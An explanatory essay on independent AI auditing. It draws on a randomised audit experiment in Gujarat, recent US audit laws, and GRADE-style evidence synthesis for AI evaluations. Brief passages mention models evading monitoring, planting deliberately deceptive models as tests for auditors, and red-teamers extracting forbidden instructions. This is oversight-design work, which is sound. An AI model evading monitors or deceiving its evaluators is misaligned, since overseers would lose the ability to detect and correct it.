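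The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a reformed system. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the remeasurements received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

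Towards the end of the second year, the colleges remeasured emissions at plants in both groups.

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
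| Remeasured particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False "compliant" readings fell by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just under the limit.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The higher fee did not make honesty much more profitable either, because doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more per plant, while the average fee rose by about $420.

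About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less secure than the one about false readings, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think that the extreme readings were genuine. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them still exceeded it.

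Those plants had good reason to respond, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. If nobody had acted on the audit reports, making them more honest would probably have done little to reduce river pollution.

The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses started. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depend on one another. A plant could secretly pay its auditor more than the fixed fee if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecking would achieve less if auditors could still win more work by being known as lenient.

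### What AI could copy from Gujarat

Central payment would be the easiest reform to copy. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a compulsory version of the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie want. The fund's administrator would pay auditors for completing agreed stages of work, without seeing their findings. Auditors would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The second condition matters as much as the first, because paying auditors for each failure would give them a reason to exaggerate.

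The fund would also have to pay for computing. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free credits for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats such credits as only partly under an evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. The law would also have to require access to the models, because no fund can buy that access.

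Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, with more capacity than the reformed system needed. AI has far fewer qualified auditors, and they specialise, so a random draw might send SecureBio's biologists to examine a system for monitoring software agents. Once the administrator had excluded auditors with the wrong skills or a conflict of interest, only one candidate might be left.

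*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes instead that the fund's administrator match auditors to the work and, when several qualify, rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A developer could object that an auditor had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick the replacement. This would remove most of the opportunity to shop for a lenient auditor, but not the biases that auditors share, as many of them have worked for the developers or move in the same circles.

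Remeasurement would work well for some AI tests. A second team could rerun a benchmark or rescore a sample of transcripts, provided the developer kept an exact copy of the model and its settings. Remeasurement would be less useful for a judgement such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a model trying to evade it. Honest experts can disagree about that, just as the 29 teams that analysed the same football records disagreed about referees. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second expert, they would have an incentive to guess what that expert would say.

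Because there are so few developers, it would be better for regulators to recheck a fifth of the tests within every audit than a random fifth of the audits. If six companies each had one audit a year and each audit had a 20% chance of a recheck, about one year in four would have no rechecks (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Rechecks should also be unannounced. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder that day, and a developer that knows the date of a visit could similarly give its alerts more attention than usual.

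To check auditors on questions of judgement, a regulator could plant faults for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the person responsible for monitoring reports it. In AI, an official could give the auditor a model trained to deceive in a known way, or a copy of a monitoring system with one alert switched off. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests similar tests of evaluators' skill, hidden among their ordinary work where possible. A bonus for finding planted faults would be much safer than one for agreeing with a colleague, because the right answer is known. An auditor who misses a planted fault is probably missing real ones too, though one who finds it may still miss kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

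### What the new laws require

American states have done more to regulate who may audit AI than to change who hires the auditors. The table combines details from *Key Institutional Considerations*, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and a law-firm summary on Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

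| Law or proposal | Must developers have audits? | Who may do them? | Who chooses the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (signed September 2026) | No | Any auditor; the state designates some as independent verification organisations | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| California AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | No | Registered auditors only, from January 2029 | The developer, if it wants an audit |
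| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" | The developer |
| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced in Congress, July 2026) | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months | Organisations licensed through the Commerce Department | – |
| California expert recommendations (November 2026) | Yes, throughout training, development and deployment | Organisations licensed by the state | Possibly the state |

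California's two laws create two classes of auditor. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells a "covered" audit must register, keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and decline work if an interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Under SB 813, organisations can seek a higher status by showing the Government Operations Agency their expertise, independence and documented methods. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some of the laws' deadlines by about a year.

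AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. They cannot assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the developer in the previous 12 months. This restriction does not cover auditors who move to developers, for whom Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period.

The definition of a covered audit may exclude some important work. According to Mondaq, it means an audit of the controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus might fall outside the definition if no state law calls for it. The tester could then be exempt from the conflict rules even though regulators rely heavily on its results.

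Neither California law requires developers to have an audit, but Mondaq notes that an audit can help limit a developer's legal liability for AI harms. This gives developers a reason to buy audits and makes lenient auditors more valuable to them.

Illinois, by contrast, makes audits compulsory for the largest developers but does not name a body to approve auditors. If the term "financially independent" limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, small specialist auditors may struggle to qualify, because there are so few developers to work for.

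California's experts went further in November, recommending that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning audits itself. The state would set the baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Auditors would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers could then not use a redaction clause to keep a finding from the state, though the public might still not see it.

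One recommendation could work against the others. The experts would put a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. The service might reduce evaluators' dependence on free credits. But the surcharge would widen the price gap between thorough and quick audits, and developers that hire their own auditors already have reason to prefer quick ones. A charge based on a developer's size would avoid this problem.

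The recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Should governments license private verifiers?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, supports the idea behind SB 813. He argues that licensed private organisations could "insulate the facts" about AI from the "coercive choices" of politics. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023. According to Scholl, who opposes both proposals, the government would set safety outcomes and license private verifiers to judge whether developers achieve them. Developers could volunteer for verification in return for partial protection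 from lawsuits, and a verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise a developer without having to drop it as a client.

The proposal has advantages. Governments often lack the technical staff to test the newest models, and laws are slow to include new testing methods. Verifiers that compete for clients might develop better tests, and a government that sets outcomes rather than procedures would not have to rewrite the law for each new one.

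Scholl replies that verifiers would compete on speed and cost instead, because a developer wants to get its licence with as little trouble as possible and its customers may not object. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because she could die in a fire. But if an AI model went wrong, other people would bear much of the harm, so a business buying one may regard light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. Scholl also doubts that penalties for bad auditing are strong enough, and points out that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

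The threat of losing a licence is particularly weak when disasters are rare. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless verifier's clients have a 2% chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance. A government that judged verifiers by outcomes could hardly tell them apart before a catastrophe happened, so it would need to inspect their work directly.

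Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. Scholl argues, least convincingly, that it would also destroy the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. Under the proposal in *Key Institutional Considerations*, verifiers would compete for work from the fund, which could send more of it to those with better records. Gujarat's auditors couldn't choose their plants, but the accuracy bonuses still gave them a reason to outdo one another. Rewarding good audits would be harder in AI, because there is no measure of their quality as good as the second readings used to check accuracy in Gujarat.

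Scholl's warning applies most strongly where developers choose and pay the verifier and a favourable certificate protects them in court. California's four experts seem to have taken this danger seriously. Even with Hadfield among them, they recommended that the state consider assigning auditors.

A body that inspects the auditors would help even if developers keep choosing them. Congress created one for American financial auditing in 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after a series of accounting scandals. The Board decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors, but companies still pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator wanted Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress declined. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke accreditation.

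*Key Institutional Considerations* describes how inspectors might examine some audits at random, along with those that had serious consequences or attracted credible complaints. An auditor whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and after repeated failures it would get no new assignments. Auditors could not sell advice to the developers they audit, because a lucrative consulting contract could undo the benefits of a fixed audit fee.

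Inspections could also encourage box-ticking. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. If inspectors mainly check whether an auditor completed every form, auditors will concentrate on the forms. Planting faults for auditors to find would be a better test, since they can't find a fault by filling in a template.

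### How far an audit can be trusted

Even an honest auditor can only vouch for what it was able to examine, so two reports of "no serious problems found" may rest on very different amounts of work. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would show this difference. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system's properties. At the higher levels, it examines more of the organisation, including internal use of models, security and how managers make safety decisions.

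Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The second level requires more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a fuller assessment of risk across the company. The embedded assessments of 2026 provide some of this, but only for the parts of a company that their agreements cover.

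A high assurance level means that the auditor looked closely, not that the model is safe. One developer might get a first-level audit that finds no problem, while another gets a second-level audit that finds that staff routinely ignore alerts from its monitoring system. A briefing that said "the first company passed and the second did not" would make the second look worse for allowing a closer look, even though the first may ignore its alerts too. To compare the two, an official would need to see the assurance level beside each result and anything the first auditor had not examined.

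Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so an annual audit, such as Illinois requires, could be several models behind before the next one. A yearly audit might be enough for parts of a company that change more slowly, such as its process for approving releases, but it isn't enough for the company's newest model.

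### When the auditor cannot tell

An audit that can only end in "pass" or "fail" rewards a developer for withholding evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches dangerous behaviour by its internal agents, but its records show several missed cases. The developer fails if the auditor sees those records, but may pass if it withholds them and the auditor finds nothing wrong in the remaining documents.

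*Key Institutional Considerations* therefore proposes treating a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. Before testing began, the auditor would write down what it planned to examine and what evidence it needed. The developer could object to a request and offer an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would settle any dispute. The report would separate what passed, what failed and what the auditor could not assess because information was missing. In the example, the company could no longer pass the audit by withholding its records.

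A finding of "insufficient evidence" has to have consequences for the developer. If a law treats the finding like a pass, a company with bad records has a reason to withhold them. Even if the law treats it exactly like a fail, the company loses nothing by withholding the records and can keep the details of the failure private. A regulator could make withholding less attractive by imposing a restriction until the evidence arrives, such as a ban on using the model for the purpose in question, and by being more lenient about failures that the company discloses and fixes.

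Companies may not provide required evidence if officials do not enforce the requirement. In Gujarat, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, although the legal penalties included closure and disconnection. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others chose to risk the penalties.

Missing evidence is not always the developer's fault, as the inconclusive main result of the virus trial showed. An audit report should distinguish evidence that somebody withheld from evidence that nobody has produced yet. A regulator can order a company to hand over withheld evidence, but producing the missing evidence may require a new experiment or a better method.

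Auditors could also abuse the finding of "insufficient evidence". An auditor that wants to be invited back might report it despite having seen enough to fail the company, and one that fears blame might report it about everything. An auditor should therefore have to name the missing evidence, explain how it could change the conclusion and say who could supply it. Inspectors could then check whether the evidence was missing and whether the auditor had asked for it.

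## Methods for combining studies that limit the reviewer's discretion

Even if every evaluation and audit is honest, the person who combines the results can change the answer by choosing which ones to count. In an invented example, eight equally precise studies measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it, and find risk ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.2. The natural average for ratios is the geometric mean, here the eighth root of their product, which is 1.25, so AI seems to make success about 25% more likely. If the reviewer leaves out the three highest results, the average falls to 1.01 and AI seems to make no difference, while leaving out the three lowest raises it to 1.53.

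The usual statistics don't show that studies have been left out. Suppose there are eight studies, each with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.84 times its estimate, and their results differ only by chance. Pooling all eight gives an interval of 1.01 to 1.55, which just excludes "no effect" (a ratio of 1). Pooling only the five with the lowest estimates gives 0.77 to 1.32, which includes it. An official who sees only the second interval can't tell that the other three studies exist.

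The reviewer may have had defensible reasons. Perhaps the three studies with the highest results used models without safeguards, recruited people with some biology training, or lasted only a day.

In a systematic review, the reviewers try to settle such choices before the results can influence them. They aim to find all the relevant studies and combine them by rules they have already written down. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) lists ten steps. In the first three, before they start to search, the reviewers define the question, decide which kinds of study are eligible and plan their methods.

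### The protocol, the search and the inclusion rules

A review's protocol, like an analysis plan registered before an experiment, stops reviewers from switching to a more convenient question or outcome. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, tell Cochrane's reviewers to choose up to seven outcomes that matter to the people making the decision, whether or not the studies measured them. A summary table on compression stockings for long flights therefore has a row for deaths, although none of the 2,821 passengers in the studies died. If a review of AI uplift listed "completes the whole task" as an outcome in advance, the writer couldn't quietly replace it with "gets further at individual steps".

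A protocol protects a review less than it protects an experiment, because most of the studies already exist when the reviewer writes the protocol. Someone who has read the eight uplift studies could write the rule "only models with their safeguards on", knowing exactly which results it would remove. Publishing the draft for comment helps, because other people who have read the studies may notice this. It also helps to have someone with different sympathies write the inclusion rules.

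The search is meant to stop reviewers from relying on the studies they happen to know or like. It covers databases of published papers and, where it seems worthwhile, registries of planned studies and regulators' files. The languages it covers can also matter. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of a treatment for chronic hives in which 24 of the 34 relevant trials were in Chinese. It also notes that even a thorough search will miss a study that nobody registered or submitted for publication.

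In a careful review, two people then apply the inclusion rules separately, compare their decisions, and list the studies they excluded with a reason for each. This keeps one person from dropping an inconvenient study unnoticed. In the invented example, a reader could look up the three excluded studies and see that they had the highest results.

### The antidepressant trials that journals did not publish

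In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues published the best-known measurement of selective reporting. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies that want approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the protocols before the trials begin, so it can tell if a company hides a trial or switches its main outcome.

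The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner's team thought conveyed a positive result, and three were reported as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive.

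Missing trials explain only about half of that gap. If the journals had accurately reported the 51 trials they published, 37 (73%) would have looked positive. The 11 misreported trials account for the rest. A reviewer who found every unpublished trial would still have been misled unless she also checked the published trials against their protocols.

Selective reporting exaggerated a real effect. Antidepressants beat placebo by 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and by 0.41 in the journals, a 32% increase. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. Turner's team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them.

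Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013 and found that reporting had improved. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). Six of the other negative trials were not published. The last two were published only in a single paper that pooled them, used an unplanned method to account for patients who dropped out, and reported a positive result.

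The exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. It disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, though those tend to be the doses that did well in trials. They think it's reasonable to attribute much of the improvement to new rules on registering trials, but they can't rule out that it would have happened anyway because of scandal and lawsuits. The rules are poorly enforced, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines remains uncollected.

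Summaries add further distortion. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* follows 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. Journals published 25 of the 52 negative trials, and ten of those papers reported positive results by omitting or switching outcomes. Another five reported the negative result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. Someone who read only the abstracts would therefore have recognised at most ten of the 52 trials as negative. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of reporting bias in research on 40 medical conditions.

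### Judging the studies, then pooling them

After selecting the studies, reviewers rate each one's risk of bias using a fixed checklist that covers items such as randomisation and blinding. A reviewer cannot call a study weak just because she dislikes its result, since she must name the flaw and look for the same flaw in the studies whose results she likes.

Guyatt and colleagues also give rules for using the ratings. If studies at high risk of bias carry most of the weight (they suggest a cut-off between 55% and 65%), the reviewers normally pool all the studies and lower their confidence in the answer. If the better studies carry enough weight and their results differ from those of the worse ones, the reviewers use only the better studies. If the results are similar, they use all the studies and don't lower their confidence, because the flaws evidently had little effect on the results.

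In a review of steroids for patients in hospital with pneumonia, three trials at low risk of bias found that steroids shortened the stay by one day, while six at high risk found a reduction of 4.4 days. The rules require the reviewer to report one day, whereas a reviewer who was free to choose could have reported either figure or something in between.

Reviewers still have to decide how many flaws make a study "high risk". Guyatt and colleagues found one review that required a single flaw, another that required two out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one questionable, but they doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number. Raters also often disagree with each other when they use Cochrane's current tool for judging trials.

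Having two people rate each study independently exposes some of this disagreement. It protects well against one person's carelessness or bias, but not against a bias they share. Two employees of the same AI institute, for example, may well excuse the same flaws. The checklist also doesn't cover every problem. In the Cochrane review of industry sponsorship, sponsored trials passed most checks but still favoured the sponsor.

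If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers then pool them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Pooling keeps reviewers from relying on a count of significant results, which can mislead. In the invented example, only the study with a ratio of 2.2 has an interval that excludes 1, so a reviewer could truthfully write that "seven of eight studies found no significant effect", even though the eight together suggest that AI helps.

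If the studies are too different to average, the reviewers can write a structured narrative. They group the studies by features they chose in advance, such as the type of task, and report the same details for each. Reviewers can slant a narrative more easily than an average, because they choose the words that describe the results. But they can't describe one striking result at length and mention the others only in a footnote, because they have to report the same details for every study.

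### GRADE's levels and reasons for downgrading

In the last main step, the reviewers say how much they trust the answer. The most widely used system for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels. More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. The definitions below follow the GRADE Working Group's wording, reprinted in *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*. The last column adapts GRADE's standard phrases, from *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, to a finding about AI.

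| Certainty | What it means | How the summary words it |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "AI raises the success rate" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but may be substantially different | "AI probably raises the success rate" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | "AI may raise the success rate" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | "The effect of AI is very uncertain" |

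The fixed phrases limit the person who writes the final sentence, who usually has more freedom than anyone else in the process. A press officer can still replace "may" with "does", but anyone who checks the table can see the change. Schünemann and colleagues also advise reviewers to explain imprecision by saying whether the interval includes both "little or no effect" and an important benefit or harm, rather than by calling the result statistically significant or not. Under that advice, the reassuring briefing on the virus trial would not have included the word "significantly".

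Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". Evidence from other comparisons normally starts at "low", because the people who chose to use a treatment may have differed from those who did not. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons, usually by one level for each serious problem and two for a very serious one:

- **Risk of bias.** The studies had flaws of the kind on the checklist, such as losing many participants.
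- **Inconsistency.** The studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness.** The studies examined different people, products, comparisons or outcomes from those in the question. A trial on biology students is indirect evidence about complete beginners.
- **Imprecision.** There were too few participants or events, so the interval is wide. One rule of thumb asks for 400 events.
- **Publication bias.** Researchers have probably withheld some results because of what they showed. Guyatt and colleagues say that reviewers should consider lowering the rating even without proof of this if the studies are all small and industry paid for most or all of them.

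Reviewers can also raise the rating of sound non-randomised evidence if the effect is very large. A ratio above 2 can justify raising the rating by one level, and a ratio above 5 by two, because hidden differences between the groups seldom produce effects that big. The link between sleeping face down and sudden infant death has an odds ratio of about 4.5, which is enough to raise the rating by one level.

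Reviewers can also raise the rating when more exposure brings more effect, but a third factor can produce the same pattern. Studies once found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The real cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee. A study of AI could mislead in the same way if the heaviest users of a chatbot did best in the laboratory, since they might just have been the most diligent.

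GRADE also requires the table to show absolute numbers beside the ratio. A risk ratio of 2 could mean that the success rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, or from 20% to 40%. In the first case, a developer who wants to reassure will be tempted to quote the absolute difference, while a campaigner who wants to alarm will prefer "doubles the risk".

These methods still require judgement. Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a problem is "serious" or "very serious", and that can change the verb in the summary. But each must give a written reason, so an outsider can see exactly where they disagree and decide who has the better case.

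### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Reviewers who follow their own rules can still reach opposite conclusions if the rules differ. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

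The cancer agency considers only publicly available evidence, while the food authority also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to get the chemical approved. Outsiders can check the public studies, but these may be an unrepresentative selection. The companies' studies add a great deal of data, but they come from firms that would lose money from an unfavourable answer.

The cancer agency and the food authority disagreed to some extent about glyphosate, but they also asked somewhat different questions. The cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people normally encounter, and it considered commercial weedkillers as well as pure glyphosate. The food authority examined the pure chemical to help the European Union decide whether to keep it on the market, and it set safe levels of exposure.

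Reviewers of AI evidence must decide whether to include developers' private results, because developers run most of the tests and leave many of the results unpublished. A review limited to public evidence omits most of what is known about the newest models, but if it includes private results, readers have to trust data they can't see. It is probably best to do the analysis both ways and report both results, so that the regulator can see whether the conclusion depends on trusting the developer.

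### What has to change for AI

Medical reviewers can usually assume that a pill tested in 2015 is the same pill people take today, but AI models change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that companies may update models without telling the businesses that rely on them. Suppose (again with invented figures) that studies of the leading models found risk ratios of 1.0 in 2024, 1.2 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. The pooled figure would be 1.24, which is too high for the old models and too low for the new one, so a regulator deciding about the next model needs to see the trend.

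Reviewers should state in the protocol how they will group models, for example by release date or by score on a common benchmark. Otherwise they could choose the grouping that makes the trend look steep or flat. They should also treat results on older models as indirect evidence about newer ones, and lower the rating of that evidence.

AI test results are also often less independent than they look. If ten developers report results from the same set of questions, a flaw in the questions affects all ten results. If n equally precise results have errors with a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, ten results contain about as much information as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent results. Turner and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in trials that compared several doses with one placebo group by counting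 the people on placebo once, instead of once for each dose.

AI regulators have nothing like the FDA's files on antidepressants. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Such an institute could produce a much better review than academics who see only published reports. But it could compare the results with the developers' original plans only if it received the plans before the results, as the FDA does.

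Until someone has the full set of results, reviewers should consider what a developer would have wanted to find. GRADE lets reviewers take the likely direction of a bias into account. For example, unblinded trials of an added malaria drug found no more side effects than without it. Doctors who know that a patient is taking an extra drug tend to blame it for symptoms, so the reviewers saw no reason to lower their confidence in the finding. Similarly, if a developer made little effort to draw out a model's abilities, that is a strong reason to doubt a finding that the model can't do a dangerous task, but no reason to worry less if the model completed it. This reasoning is less reliable when the bias could go either way, as a developer's can.

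Hardly any reviews in AI use methods that limit the reviewer's discretion. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds too few reputable ways of combining evidence for AI policy and observes that AI researchers give surveys and pooled analyses less prestige than new findings. The best-known synthesis, the *International AI Safety Report*, relies on its expert writers to pick good sources.

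### One claim and three kinds of evidence

A short certainty table shows how GRADE might be applied to the claim that the newest model at least doubles a beginner's chance of completing the laboratory steps for making a virus. The benchmark results are invented, as are the results of red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave or give up forbidden information. The trial is the one by Hong and colleagues. GRADE normally rates all the evidence on an outcome together, but the table rates each kind separately to make the reasons easier to see.

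| Evidence | Result | Starting level | Reasons for lowering it | Certainty about the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal benchmark (invented) | The model answers 80% of 300 written laboratory questions correctly; specialists answer 45% | Low | Very indirect: no beginners and no laboratory. The developer chose what to publish | Very low |
| Outside red-teaming (invented) | In two weeks, six specialists get usable instructions on 7 of 10 forbidden topics | Low | No comparison group. Indirect: specialists, not beginners | Very low |
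| Randomised trial (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% finish with AI, 6.6% without | High | Very imprecise: nine successes. Indirect: models from mid-2025 | Very low |

The summary would have to say that the newest model's effect on a beginner's chance of success is very uncertain. A rating of "very low certainty" describes the evidence, so it does not mean that the risk is low. A briefing that reported it as "very low risk" would reassure regulators without good evidence.

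The table also shows how much discretion the rater still has. The trial loses two levels for imprecision and one for indirectness. A rater who called the imprecision "serious" and took off one level instead of two would rate the evidence "low", and the summary could then say that the model "may" have little effect. Two levels seem right because nine successes are far below the rule of thumb of 400, but a reader can see the reason and disagree.

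Medical researchers built this rating system for treatments, and one weakness is that it could put nearly every important claim about AI risk at the bottom of the scale. The rating would then fail to separate flimsy evidence from fairly good evidence, and a developer could quote "very low certainty" as an argument for doing nothing. More trials of the same kind would not fix this soon. At the success rate in the virus trial, producing 400 successes would take about 6,800 participants. Researchers could use an easier task, but that would make the evidence less direct.

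It also helps to rate narrower claims, such as the claim that specialists can get forbidden instructions out of the model. The red-teaming result supports this claim with high certainty, because seven successes are enough to prove that it can be done. Medicine has a similar exception to the rule that studies without a comparison group are weak. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel. Bowels rarely perforate spontaneously, so the researchers could attribute the perforations to the colonoscopies without a comparison group.

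The exception applies only when an attempt succeeds. If the six specialists had got nothing in two weeks, a better team might still have succeeded in a third week. The regulator would learn much more from a table with separate rows for "specialists can get past the safeguards" and "beginners succeed more often" than from a single rating for "biological risk".

### Reporting standards that make results comparable

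Reviewers can't combine results if the reports leave out what the evaluators did. OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for example, included a test of laboratory protocols, ProtocolQA, which the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change probably improved the test, but a reviewer who set that score beside another developer's score on the original version would be comparing two different tests with the same name.

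STREAM is a standard for transparent reporting of written tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and produced a checklist of 28 questions in six groups. Under the standard, a report should give the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, the number of questions and runs, and the uncertainty in the score. It should also describe how humans did on the same test, or explain why nobody made the comparison.

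Some of the questions target slanted interpretation. The report should state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the developer wrote that down in advance. It should also mention notable disagreements about what the results mean and say how long staff had to interpret them before release. An official would want to know, for example, if staff had two days and one of the developer's biologists disagreed with the interpretation.

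Publishing some details would help people misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show these details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include its statement in the report. This is a sensible compromise, but readers then have to trust the third party, and they need to know whether it checked the details or only received them.

STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, so a developer could answer all 28 questions about a badly chosen test and get full marks. Regulators therefore shouldn't treat a high STREAM score as a sign that the model is safe. Reviewers can use the score to see whether there is enough information to judge the test's quality.

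*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore. It advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way. But it allows them to prompt each model differently if they want to know the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another. That is right for measuring danger, but some of the difference between two models' scores may then reflect how much effort the evaluators put into prompting each one.

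Evaluators often adjust their prompts until the model does well and then report the score on the same questions, which inflates it. The Network's guidance also suggests using most of the questions (typically 70% to 80%) for adjustments and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score, with a handful for early experiments. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If a test has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50 for the end, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

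Evaluators should also record every setting they tried and discarded, and why. If reviewers could see this record, they could tell whether a published score was typical or the best of many. This would give them some of the help that the FDA's files gave reviewers of antidepressant trials.

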